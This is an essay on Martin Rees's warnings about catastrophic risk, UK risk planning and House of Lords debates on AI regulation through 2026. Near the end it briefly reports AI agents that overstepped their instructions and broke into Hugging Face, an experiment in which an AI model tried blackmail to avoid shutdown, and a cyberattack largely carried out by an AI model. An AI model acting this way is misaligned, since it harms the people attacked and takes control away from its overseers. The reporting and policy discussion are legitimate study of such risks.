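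Rees told the House of Lords that the country was still in denial about "newly emergent mega-threats". He named engineered viruses, massive cyberattacks, cascading infrastructure failures and accidental nuclear war, but not AI. He said that after Covid-19 nobody could dismiss such worries as "flaky doom-mongering". He criticised the risk register for its secrecy and shortage of outside experts. He also said that two years was too short a horizon for risks that grew every year, and that the country needed to plan "maybe 20 years ahead".

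He welcomed the Framework and thought real progress was close if the head of resilience was a strong appointment and the Chancellor paid for the plans. He guessed the sums were "probably quite modest". He also wanted a Cabinet minister responsible full-time for resilience and an independent institute, set up by law, that could tell Parliament whether ministers' claims were true.

Unlike Rees, the committee had doubted that a new minister would help, after the former minister Oliver Letwin told it that any such minister would be "starved of funds" and powerless against the Chancellor. Rees also asked for a more rigorous assessment of which scenarios were most probable, while the committee had put more weight on coping with the unpredictable. Both approaches are reasonable, but they compete for money. The more a government trusts its estimates of probability, the more it will spend on defences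 against particular threats rather than on spare capacity.

### How AI is now listed

Officials added AI to the National Risk Register in August 2023 as a "chronic risk", a continuing danger that develops over time. Climate change and antibiotic resistance were in the same category. The short entry on AI gave misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness as examples of the harm. Officials scored sudden emergencies, such as floods and terrorist attacks, for likelihood and impact, but they gave AI neither score.

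In July 2025 the government published a Resilience Action Plan and a separate Chronic Risks Analysis, which covers AI among 26 long-term risks. This follows the 2022 promise to assess such risks by a separate method. The method suits gradual effects on jobs or public trust but is poorly suited to a sudden disaster. If criminals used AI to shut down the power grid, the emergency would fall under cyberattack or power failure, and a planner who looked only at those entries could miss that AI had made the attack easier. An AI system that escaped human control would not fit well in either the list of chronic risks or the list of emergencies.

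### Cost, false precision and public alarm

The main argument against the committee's reforms is cost. Arbuthnot admitted that a Chancellor would be reluctant to take money from schools and hospitals to prepare for something that might not happen for 20 years. Another member accepted that the country would never use some of the spare capacity it paid for. The committee replied that prevention is much cheaper than cure, citing research that found the benefits of reducing disaster risk average about four times the costs.

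That average is good evidence for flood defences but a poor guide to an unprecedented plague, because the return on preventing one depends on a probability nobody knows. Suppose that £100 million a year halves the risk of a £1 trillion disaster. If the risk was one in 1,000 a year, the spending saves an average of £500 million a year. If it was one in 10,000, the spending saves £50 million a year, which is less than it costs.

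The committee also blamed the Treasury's practice of discounting, which gives a benefit less weight the later it arrives. This seems a smaller obstacle than the members thought. At the Treasury's standard rate of 3.5 per cent, a benefit in 20 years counts for about half its value, so a project that returned four times its cost by then would still be worth twice its cost after discounting. Politicians' incentives probably matter more. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman pointed out that any one major disaster is unlikely to happen during a government's term, so ministers gain little by preparing for it.

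The committee thought that scores for likelihood and impact could create false confidence, and wanted officials to score the country's vulnerability as well. Vulnerability is often easier to measure than a threat such as future terrorism, because engineers can, for example, count the hospitals without generators. But a vulnerability score based on guesswork can be as misleading as the other two. The government refuses to assess malicious risks more than two years ahead. This avoids giving later risks falsely precise scores, but readers may take a missing score to mean that there is no risk.

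Some officials also feared that frank warnings would frighten people. In response, the committee cited Sweden, whose government had sent every household a brochure called *If Crisis or War Comes*. Arbuthnot said people received it well and remembered it. One successful brochure does not prove that governments should publish everything, and the Cabinet Office reasonably objected on security grounds to publishing the emergency plans of power stations and water companies. But the committee members had read part of the secret assessment and judged that much of it could safely be public.

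Secrecy has drawbacks too. Baroness Brinton told the House that health officials had held a series of exercises before the pandemic, including one in 2016 on MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. A doctor, Moosa Qureshi, had to bring legal challenges to see and publish the reports. If outside experts had read them in 2016, they might have asked why the plans still assumed the next pandemic would be influenza.

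### What the inquiry changed

Baroness Neville-Rolfe, who answered the debate for the government, described the report as "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by Rees, according to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). Rees deserves credit for the inquiry, though the pandemic gave him the opportunity. The reforms that followed are much harder to credit to the inquiry.

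The government wrote that it had identified many of the improvements separately, and the dates partly support this. In March 2021, nine months before the report, ministers had already promised a resilience strategy and a review of the risk assessment. The Royal Academy of Engineering contributed to that review, and the National Audit Office was examining the same failures. A former minister on the committee was sceptical, saying that neither ministers nor officials had shown much urgency when giving evidence. But Hargreaves had told the committee that finding independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round", so officials knew of at least one of the main faults.

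The inquiry most clearly influenced the details of the assessment. Officials worked with the committee during their review, and said they would consider vulnerability more closely because of its recommendations and the Academy's. The yearly debate is another concession to the committee. These changes would probably have been smaller or slower without the inquiry, but the pandemic had already convinced ministers that the old system needed reform.

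The government did not set up the independent Office, which mattered most to Arbuthnot and Rees. The committee could not press for it because it had ceased to exist on the day it reported. In July 2024 Baroness Hallett, chair of the official Covid-19 Inquiry, also recommended an independent statutory body to examine the country's readiness for emergencies.

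## Artificial intelligence in his speeches and public statements, 2015 to 2026

In May 2023 Rees signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Two months later he told the House of Lords that talk of extinction might be scaremongering, and that he worried more about failures of the electricity grid and the internet. His speeches are a better guide to how much he fears AI than the statements he signed, because he chose his own words in them.

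### Which appeals he signed

Campaigners have published at least five appeals on AI that Rees might have joined, and two of them certainly carry his name. Their supporters asked for the following:

- January 2015: more research on making AI reliable and useful to society. Rees signed.
- March 2023: a six-month moratorium on developing more advanced AI. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, but whether Rees was one of them is unconfirmed.
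- May 2023: a worldwide effort to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Rees signed.
- October 2025: a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute organised this appeal, and again Rees's signature is unconfirmed.
- The campaign that the pressure group ControlAI runs among British parliamentarians: binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Rees was not on its list of supporters in May 2026.

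The 2015 letter followed a private conference that the Future of Life Institute and CSER organised and Jaan Tallinn funded, according to CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities research centre. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports that all three of CSER's founders signed. Rees also sat on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board, according to Gizmodo, so he was supporting his own colleagues' project.

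In the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories made a mild request. They wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and proposed no limit on what companies could build. They included Nick Bostrom and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who thinks superintelligence is a long way off.

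Rees signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023. Its signatories agree that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. Other signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Center lists Rees, as a Cambridge professor of physics, under "Other Notable Figures" rather than "AI Scientists".

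ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* opens with a version of the same sentence, then makes the much more specific demand that Britain keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. ControlAI has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians since November 2024, by its own count, and over 100 support the campaign. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that by July 2026 Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the campaign there. Rees's absence from the list is only weak evidence that he disagrees, because ControlAI may never have asked him and members can share a campaign's aims without joining it.

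### The speech of 24 July 2023

Rees gave his fullest parliamentary account of AI in a debate on 24 July 2023. The complete text is in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes the official record. Much of his speech condenses *On the Future*. He again defended people's right to contest a machine's decision about surgery or a prison sentence, and wanted the wealth of digital companies to pay for more carers.

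Rees found a new example in ChatGPT, the conversational program that OpenAI released in November 2022. He thought it made legal work especially vulnerable, because the legal literature is vast but self-contained and a machine can process all of it.

He then said that the year's headlines about human extinction "may be scaremongering", but that the misuse or malfunction of AI was "certainly a potential societal threat on the scale of a pandemic". Six months earlier, in the debate on extreme risks, he had left AI out of his list of new mega-threats. He did not explain the change. The public warnings of spring 2023, including the one he signed, seem a likelier cause than the release of ChatGPT, which was already available when he made the earlier speech.

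Rees was more concerned about dependence on networks than about a "takeover" by superintelligence, which he called a science-fiction scenario. He said a failure of the electricity grid, GPS or the internet could cause "societal breakdowns that cascade globally".

AI could make this worse because it runs such networks so well that operators have good reason to hand over control. After some years, they might employ nobody who could run the grid by hand, and a fault that an engineer would once have corrected could spread. His chief fear in a debate about AI was only partly about AI, because all these networks can also fail without it, for example in a severe solar storm.

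The speech is compatible with the statement Rees had signed. Someone can think extinction unlikely and still want governments to work on preventing it, because expected loss depends on the harm as well as the probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people this century and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a network collapse that kills 50 million. The expected losses are 8 million and 5 million deaths. There would be reason to make both a global priority, even though the collapse is a hundred times more likely. Rees had reasoned the same way in *On the Future*.

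Rees's tone is harder to reconcile with his signature. The Center for AI Safety had published the statement to open up discussion of AI's most severe risks, and excited headlines were a predictable result. Rees helped cause those headlines, then suggested they might be scaremongering. He may have signed mainly for the comparison with pandemics, which he repeated in his speech. People who cite his signature as evidence that he expects AI to wipe out humanity overstate his view.

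Rees argued that developers should test new algorithms thoroughly before wide use, just as drug companies must test a medicine before the government approves it. A drug trial measures what one substance does to patients with a particular disease, and a similar trial would suit a program with one job, such as reading scans or scoring credit applications. But a general-purpose program like ChatGPT has too many uses for anyone to test them all. Network failures may also come from interactions between systems, which testing each system alone would miss. His proposal therefore suits the everyday harms in his speech better than the cascading failure he feared most.

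Rees also worried about how rules on AI would be enforced. A few multinational companies dominate the industry, and he pointed out that companies that move between countries to avoid tax could do the same to avoid AI rules. He asked how Britain could help set up an enforceable system "with global range", but did not answer the question.

### The debates of January 2026

By January 2026 some members of the Lords wanted much more drastic action. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a debate on 8 January by citing a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, that autonomous AI systems might evade human control. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), Fairfax wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and press for an international ban. In support he quoted the extinction statement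 of 2023. Rees did not speak in the debate. He had signed the statement, but it does not mention a ban, so his signature did not commit him to one.

The contribution closest to Rees's concerns came from Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green peer who doubts that language models alone will ever reach human-level intelligence. She described a power cut in Berlin that had begun the previous Saturday and hit 45,000 households, four hospitals and 74 care homes. Many of them had no electricity until Wednesday. She then gave a concrete case of the dependence that Rees had described in general terms. Northumberland's council is testing a flood prediction service for valleys prone to flash floods. AI might warn people there sooner than older methods do, but only while the power and data links work, and a bad storm can cut both.

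On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government to seek an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He argued that each company feels it has to move faster because its rivals are doing so, which means none can safely stop alone. An agreement that covered everyone would remove that pressure, he said. He pointed out that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said the week before that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Hunt cited as precedents a nuclear treaty from the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98 per cent of countries have ratified.

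Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher and an engineer at Oxford, replied that a moratorium "would be unenforceable". He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. In the meantime, he wanted ministers to consult on a law requiring companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced systems.

Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, said that enforcement of a moratorium on superintelligence might fail. North Korea managed to build nuclear weapons even though they require enormous plants that other countries can observe. He thought superintelligence would need far fewer resources and be much easier to hide, so a moratorium would hold back only those who obeyed it.

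Markham's objection seems too pessimistic about current technology. In the earlier debate, Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park had noted that the most advanced systems depend on chips that only scarce, specialised machines can make, and that companies install them in massive data centres. Governments can find buildings of that size and control the sale of the chips. The objection would become much stronger if researchers learned to get the same abilities from less hardware, or if somebody stole a finished model. A moratorium might therefore be enforceable for some years if the United States and China both wanted it. Baroness Neville-Jones, who thought a moratorium highly desirable, saw no chance of American support while Donald Trump was president.

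Rees did not speak on 29 January either, so his view of Hunt's proposal has to be inferred. In 2018 he doubted that a treaty against autonomous weapons would work, and he would probably doubt a moratorium too, which puts him closer to Tarassenko than to Hunt. Tarassenko's plan for compulsory tests also resembles the drug-style trials that Rees proposed in 2023. Britain already had a weak version of those trials. The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by January 2026, but companies took part voluntarily and, unlike a drug regulator, the institute could not keep a product off the market.

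### The speech of 4 June 2026

Rees spoke about AI again on 4 June 2026 in Grand Committee, where members of the Lords debate outside the main chamber and do not vote. Parallel Parliament's *AI Regulation Bill* (2026) includes his speech, but the members were debating a question, not a bill. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, had asked what the government thought of the case for an AI regulation bill. UK Parliament has a page for a separate debate on an actual Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill.

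Holmes told the committee that he wanted a new law applying principles such as transparency, accountability and inclusion to every sector of the economy (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Businesses would have officers responsible for AI, and labelling would help writers and artists whose work AI companies use without permission or payment.

The government prefers to leave AI to each field's existing regulators, and in January 2026 it asked 19 of them for plans. Holmes asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator, and how citizens who meet AI in hospitals, schools and the tax system could expect consistent treatment from so many separate bodies.

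Most members had only about two minutes to speak. Rees said that the spread of machines into office work, law and surgery "clearly needs regulation at a national level", and that the rules should leave room for innovation. He did not say whether he supported Holmes's law or a single regulator. The table compares this speech with his 2023 speech.

| | July 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of extinction | "may be scaremongering" | "may be an exaggeration" |
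| Main fear | Failure of networks on which people depend | "Breakdowns or sabotage" of such networks |
| How serious | On the scale of a pandemic | "The biggest scare we face in coming decades" |
| What to do | Test algorithms as companies test drugs; build a global system of rules | National rules for AI at work; no specific method for network risks |
| Why regulation is hard | Companies can move between countries | Cybercriminals and makers of viruses are hard to find |
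| Wealth from AI | Redistribute it to pay carers | Not mentioned |

Rees's language about extinction has softened a little. In 2023 he attributed the warnings to unnamed experts in excited headlines. In 2026 he named Hinton, who had since won a Nobel Prize, and said only that Hinton might be overstating the danger. Rees also added the risk of sabotage to that of breakdown, which brought the argument closer to his older one about the harm small groups can do.

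Lack of time probably explains some of the omissions, since the second speech is about half as long as the first. But he still repeated, almost word for word, his prediction that language models "will surely confront us" with fake news, photos and videos. Much of this had already happened. Lord Colgrain had told the House in January that a new story about the malicious use of AI, such as fraud or faked images, appeared every week.

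His claim about "the biggest scare" is the strongest he makes in either speech, but it is ambiguous. He had just called for "a method of doing all we can to prevent such spreads", so he probably meant a breakdown that cascades around the world, whatever starts it. A moment earlier he had mentioned both rogue viruses and cybercriminals, so it would be wrong to conclude that he now ranks AI above engineered disease.

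Rees used nuclear weapons to explain why regulation is difficult. The "Atomic Energy Authority" works, he said, because building a bomb takes large and conspicuous facilities, whereas people who develop viruses or attack computers can work unseen. (He presumably meant the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.)

Rees is right about people who use AI to do harm. But only a few companies build the most powerful systems, and their data centres are at least as conspicuous as a nuclear plant. Although he did not draw this conclusion, his comparison with nuclear plants is therefore a good argument for regulating those companies while they develop a system, when inspectors would know where to go.

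Among the other speakers, Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, cited Claude Mythos, a model whose abilities Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release. He said Anthropic had held it back by choice, and a company that cared more about profit might not have done so. Tarassenko wanted Parliament to make the AI Security Institute an independent body, because a future government could otherwise close it overnight.

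Baroness Harding of Winscombe asked for a commission like the one Mary Warnock led in the 1980s. Warnock and her colleagues limited research on human embryos to 14 days, when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only a couple of days, and the limit has lasted 40 years. Lord Young of Acton opposed a new regulator because he thought that AI companies already had commercial reasons to be safe, and that the cost of compliance would protect large companies from small competitors.

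Rees agreed with most of the speakers that Britain needs rules, but he was almost alone in making the collapse of networks his main worry. The government's most relevant answer to him came when the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied to another member. She described the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require the organisations it covers to manage digital, physical and operational risks, whatever their cause. The bill would apply whether a hacker, a flood or a faulty AI system had shut down a power station, so it might do more about cascading failure than the law Holmes wanted.

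In 2024, ministers promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but their 2026 programme included no such bill. On 16 July 2026, the government still answered a question about AI legislation by pointing to a planned bill to make regulation promote economic growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### His ranking and recent events

Rees worries more about failing networks than about a machine that pursues its own ends. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 partly supports him. The security company sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost systems. The outage involved neither an attacker nor a rogue AI. It is good evidence that one mistake can spread around the world within hours when many organisations depend on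 the same supplier. The update had also passed CrowdStrike's automated checks, so testing before release, which Rees recommended for AI in 2023, can miss serious faults.

The CrowdStrike outage is much weaker evidence that such a mistake could bring down a society. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than two hours, and most customers recovered within days, although technicians had to repair many machines by hand. The Berlin power cut also ended within about a week. Failures of this size are fairly common, but an irreversible collapse would have to be far larger, and neither case is a good guide to how likely that is.

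People have also begun to use AI to attack networks. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee told the Lords in January 2026 about a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack in which one of Anthropic's models carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tasks by itself. This supports Rees's decision to add sabotage to his list, though the attackers had state backing, unlike the lone fanatics in his books.

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is harder to fit into his ranking. The intruders were AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills when they went beyond their instructions and broke into the company.

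Until then, the evidence that AI systems might act against their makers' wishes had come largely from experiments. Goldsmith had told the Lords about one in which an Anthropic system tried to blackmail an engineer after learning that it would be shut down. The Hugging Face case happened outside the laboratory. It supports Hunt and Fairfax's view that companies can lose control of what they build, and it shows that "science fiction" is a poor description of at least the smaller losses of control. It is not evidence that a superintelligence will soon seize power, because breaking into one company is very far from seizing power. Rees had given his speech five weeks earlier and could not have taken the case into account.

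The intrusion also exposes a problem with Rees's ranking. He contrasts a takeover by machines with the breakdown or sabotage of networks, but a machine that nobody controls could sabotage a network, a possibility he had allowed for in his 2014 lecture. If agents like those at Hugging Face broke into a power company, its engineers would face a network failure and a loss of control over AI at the same time. Manual controls that worked without the internet would help them with both.

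## What his scientific standing did for the subject

An Astronomer Royal who warns of engineered plagues is harder to dismiss than an unknown author with the same warning. Rees's standing may have helped make catastrophic risk respectable, so that academics could study it without harming their careers and ministers could discuss it without embarrassment. There is good evidence that his name attracted publicity and gave him access to Parliament, but much weaker evidence that it made people trust his judgement, gave him access to donors and other institutions, or protected younger researchers from ridicule. AI risk probably owes most of its present standing to other people and to the technology itself.

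### Publicity

The publishers of *Our Final Century* used Rees's rank to sell it. In *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, the Australian bookseller QBD's page for the book, the blurb writer concedes that predictions of doom are nothing new, but says that when the Astronomer Royal makes one, "we would do well to take notice". Penguin still advertises the paperback with a list of his offices, updated to show that he stopped being Astronomer Royal in 2025.

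Journalists also responded to Rees's scientific standing. Walker's BBC profile, *Prophet of doom?*, introduced him as "no less a figure than Sir Martin Rees". The reviewer at Universe Today noted that the site received many books about the end of the world, and found the familiar message strange coming from such a prominent scientist. This is close to direct evidence that Rees's rank made the book stand out.

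In spring 2003 Rees was not yet Master of Trinity, President of the Royal Society or a peer. The publicity therefore depended on his research, his honorary title and his earlier books, which Campbell praised in his review. Even without a title, an author with several successful popular books would have had a good chance of being reviewed.

The timing also helped. Editors had plenty of reasons to want a book about bioterror and bioerror that spring, whoever wrote it. Someone had posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists eighteen months earlier, the United States and Britain had just invaded Iraq over weapons it turned out not to have, and SARS, a new disease, was spreading between continents.

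### Trust in his judgement

Grayling wrote in *Apocalypse Now*, his review for the *Literary Review*, that the "provenance" of Rees's book mattered because it was the work of a distinguished scientist and not "another futurological diatribe". The American blurb went further and claimed the support of "unassailable science". But the claim it advertised was the fifty-fifty estimate, a personal judgement and one of the least scientific things in the book.

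Reviewers who had their own basis for an opinion deferred to him much less. Robert Park rejected grey goo outright, and Oliver Morton thought Rees had neglected defences. Tickell expected many readers to be sceptical because they remembered failed prophecies of doom. Turney introduced Rees by his title but still called his odds guesswork.

A hostile reviewer on the personal website Fourmilab complained that Rees labels almost everyone he names with approval or disdain. Rees calls Luis Alvarez a "Nobel physicist" but Freeman Dyson, also a celebrated physicist, only a "futurist". If the complaint is fair, Rees was using people's rank to influence whom his readers trusted, much as his publishers did.

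These reviews suggest that Rees's scientific standing got his argument considered but did not settle whether he was right. That seems about right, since readers can reasonably pick up a book because its author is famous, but they need better grounds to accept its conclusions.

The launch of CSER in 2012 is further evidence that his standing had limits. In the University of Cambridge announcement, Huw Price asked what better place there could be than Cambridge to give these risks the "academic respectability" they deserved. The BBC's headline the next day was about a robot uprising. One headline is a small sample, but having a former President of the Royal Society among the founders did not stop an editor from treating the centre as science fiction.

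### Access and money

Rees's scientific standing gave him access most clearly in Parliament. The Appointments Commission recommended him for the Lords largely because of his scientific distinction, and fifteen years later he used his seat to propose the inquiry into extreme risks. Without the seat, he could have given evidence to such a committee but not served on it.

His part in establishing CSER is harder to measure. At CSER's anniversary panel in 2021, Jaan Tallinn recalled that in 2011 the field lacked money, talented researchers and a good reputation. He thought its reputation had greatly improved since then, partly because a centre now had both "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in its title. According to CSER's summary, Tallinn credited the university's name rather than Rees, who was also on the panel. Price also appealed to the prestige of Cambridge in 2012.

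Rees may have helped to win the university over. But Price held a senior Cambridge chair himself, and Hebden reports that he was first impressed by Tallinn's standing in the computer industry. A cosmologist with the same worry would probably have surprised him less, and would have told him less about how people in the industry saw the danger.

Rees's involvement may have made donors readier to listen, but famous founders were not enough to secure funding, and the centre was slow to hire its first researchers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Sergay that the Templeton grant was "absolutely central" to the centre's success, because traditional funders rarely support long-range work across several disciplines. The grant paid for five postdoctoral researchers, and the centre then found other money for specialists in synthetic biology, environmental tipping points and AI policy. CRASSH credits Ó hÉigeartaigh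 with securing CSER's funding and recruiting its staff.

Oxford was willing to house the subject without a scientist of Rees's rank in charge. Nick Bostrom was in his early thirties and little known to the public when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005, seven years before CSER opened. The institute began within a new school that the technology author James Martin had paid for.

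### Protection for younger researchers

Tallinn thought academics needed funding, good colleagues and a credible field before they would "bet" on such unusual research topics. A famous founder like Rees might supply some of that credibility, since a young biologist can tell a sceptical colleague that a former President of the Royal Society takes the subject seriously.

Lalitha Sundaram, who joined CSER from a Cambridge biology laboratory, had a more mixed experience of Rees's fame, which could also make junior staff look like part of someone else's publicity. In her first week, *Wired* ran articles about "supermen saving the world" and the top ten risks, which did not match the careful discussions inside the centre. She worried that outsiders would dismiss the centre as hype, or as a vanity project that gave Rees another way to publish books.

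Sundaram thought the field had since become much more serious. By the time of the panel, Ó hÉigeartaigh could point to five papers in *Nature* group journals within a few months, and to another paper with more than 500 citations. Researchers with such a record depend much less on a patron. Rees credited Covid-19 with helping academics and officials see the study of global risks as rigorous.

These recollections come from people who stayed. The panel included no one who was put off by the early publicity. It would be more informative to compare the later careers of CSER's first researchers with those of similar scientists who chose conventional topics.

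### Other authors with similar warnings

Three other authors published on much the same dangers within a few years of Rees, with different kinds of standing.

| Author | Position at the time | Work | Later involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Leslie, 1996 | Philosophy professor in Canada | *The End of the World*, from an academic publisher | Further philosophical papers |
| Nick Bostrom, 2002 | Philosopher at the start of his career | "Existential Risks", in a small online journal | Founded an Oxford institute in 2005 |
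| Martin Rees, 2003 | Astronomer Royal | *Our Final Century*, from a general publisher | Lectures, the Lords, CSER |
| Richard Posner, 2004 | American federal appeals judge | *Catastrophe*, from an academic publisher | Returned mainly to law and economics |

Leslie, the closest match in subject, had covered many of the same dangers seven years earlier, including physics experiments, and had also given a numerical estimate of the risk. Rees received a BBC profile and reviews in several national newspapers, while Leslie seems to have received nothing comparable. Rees's standing is one likely reason. Other possible reasons are that Leslie spent much of his book on the doomsday argument, which is difficult for general readers, and that he wrote before the attacks of September 2001. A count of newspaper reviews for both books would be better evidence than these examples.

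Bostrom's case shows that a researcher could influence the field without being famous. Newspapers seldom review journal papers, so the lack of press coverage is little evidence of his rank. Later researchers took their standard definition of existential risk from his paper, and Rees's book had no definition they could use in the same way.

Posner was one of the best-known judges in the United States and, like Rees, not a virologist. He applied cost-benefit analysis to the collider at Brookhaven, valuing the loss of humanity, very conservatively, at $600 trillion. At that value, even a one-in-10-million chance of disaster each year would cost $60 million a year on average, which might outweigh the benefits of the experiments. His analysis gave governments a method, which reviewers had said Rees's book lacked.

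Posner nevertheless gets much less attention than Rees in later discussion of the subject. Scientific rank may have counted for more than legal rank, but persistence explains the difference at least as well. Posner wrote one book on catastrophe and moved on, while Rees kept returning to the subject for more than twenty years.

### How AI risk became respectable

Rees ranked engineered disease above AI in all his books, yet AI now dominates public argument about existential risk. His influence cannot be the main reason for AI's rise, because it should have drawn the most attention to biological risk. He may have helped indirectly, by making it easier to discuss any unprecedented catastrophe among serious people, but several other causes fit the timing better.

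Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out at length why a machine much cleverer than people might be hard to control. It became a bestseller, and Elon Musk recommended it to his followers. A private conference on AI safety took place a few months later and led to the open letter of January 2015. Rees signed the letter, but he had discussed the control problem only briefly in his own books.

Donors created jobs for people interested in the subject. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants in 2015. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $55 million to start a centre for technology policy at Georgetown University in Washington. Both gifts were far larger than any published gift to CSER, and they paid for people who could brief politicians full-time.

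AI researchers had more relevant authority than Rees. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he and Yoshua Bengio signed the extinction statement that month. Rees also signed it, adding the support of a distinguished outsider, but a reader who wanted to know whether specialists took the danger seriously would have looked for Hinton's and Bengio's signatures.

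The AI systems themselves may also have raised public concern. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. Rees was just as eminent before the rise as after it. But Pew asked about AI in general, so its results do not show how many people feared extinction, and the warnings of spring 2023, issued between the two polls, may also have contributed to the rise.

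These causes also reinforced one another, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Bostrom's book impressed donors, donors paid for research and campaigns, and better language models changed Hinton's mind about how soon the danger might arrive. Rees's standing probably mattered most before 2015, when few specialists would speak publicly about such dangers, and less as more of them did.

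By October 2025 campaigners were seeking support well beyond science. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports that the signatories of that month's appeal included Hinton and Bengio, as well as the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The organisers hoped in part to reach President Trump's supporters, and evidently doubted that eminent scientists could do that alone.

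In the same year, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings change opinions in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence that warnings can have an effect, at least shortly after people read them. But the experiments compared different messages rather than different speakers. Isolating the effect of prestige would require showing different groups the same warning, attributed to a cosmologist, an AI researcher or nobody in particular.

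### A cosmologist on viruses and software

Knowing what powers a quasar does not help anyone judge how easily a terrorist could build a virus or whether a computer program would stay under control. People trust scientists within their own field because other specialists there check their claims. An eminent cosmologist is an intelligent amateur outside his field, and the public may not notice that he has changed subject. Collider risk was the exception for Rees, because the evidence from cosmic rays was part of astrophysics.

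Rees openly admitted that he relied on specialists for much of his book. The reader therefore has to trust his choice of experts, which matters when experts disagree. For example, the synthetic biologist Sundaram doubted in 2021 that lone terrorists were yet the danger he described.

Price made a similar disclaimer. He told Sergay that the existential risk this century from synthetic biology was between zero and 10 per cent, and gave the same range for AI, then added, "I'm not an expert, I'm a philosopher." He explained that most of his estimate came from talking to people who knew far more than he did.

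When several famous people repeat one specialist's opinion, readers can easily count it more than once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being serious, and that each well-informed warning is twice as likely if the danger is serious as if it is not. Three independent warnings multiply the odds by eight and raise the reader's estimate to 47 per cent. If all three repeat the same specialist, the odds only double, and the estimate should rise to 18 per cent. A long list of eminent signatories has the same weakness unless many of them have studied the question themselves.

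A better defence of Rees is that much of his case concerns questions outside biology and computing, such as whether a laboratory may impose a small risk on everyone alive, or how much a government should spend to prevent an unlikely disaster. Virologists have no special authority on these questions, and anyone can follow his reasoning and look for mistakes. But his rank does not make the reasoning any stronger, as he accepted in his Reith Lectures.

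That defence applies to his arguments about consent and expected loss but not to his fifty-fifty estimate, which is a forecast. When he made it, he had no record of successful forecasts about society. Superforecasters, who did have such a record, later gave much lower odds of disaster, though on a somewhat different question.

### The cost of a famous number

Rees's prestige also did some harm by drawing attention to that number. Walker began his profile with it, and the bookseller's blurb wrongly gave it as the odds that our species would survive. Readers could easily mistake his guess for a measurement because it came from the Astronomer Royal and appeared next to a promise of unassailable science.

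The error about extinction probably lasted longer for the same reason. People repeat what a famous scientist is supposed to have said without checking what he wrote. The fifty-fifty figure also drew attention away from the more useful part of the book. A reader who remembers only that figure has learned nothing about why small groups are becoming more dangerous or which laboratories need better security. Since Rees never broke the total down into separate risks, a reader can't work out how much it should change if, for example, vaccines improve.

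Rees shares the blame for the confusion with his publishers. He chose to put the estimate in the prologue, though Campbell heard him agree on the radio that the title perhaps needed a question mark. In his favour, people can more easily dispute a number than a vague warning, and explain why they disagree. The estimate may also have won readers for the argument behind it. The harm was probably modest, but a sentence saying that most people would survive such a setback would have prevented most of the confusion.

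### The appeal to the Royal Society in 2026

When mathematicians turned to the Royal Society in September 2026, another single estimate of risk was in the news. AI executives had warned of a 10 per cent chance that the technology would lead to human extinction within a decade, according to Luckhurst (2026) in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* The executives know the technology far better than Rees does but, like him, they have no reliable way to calculate such a figure.

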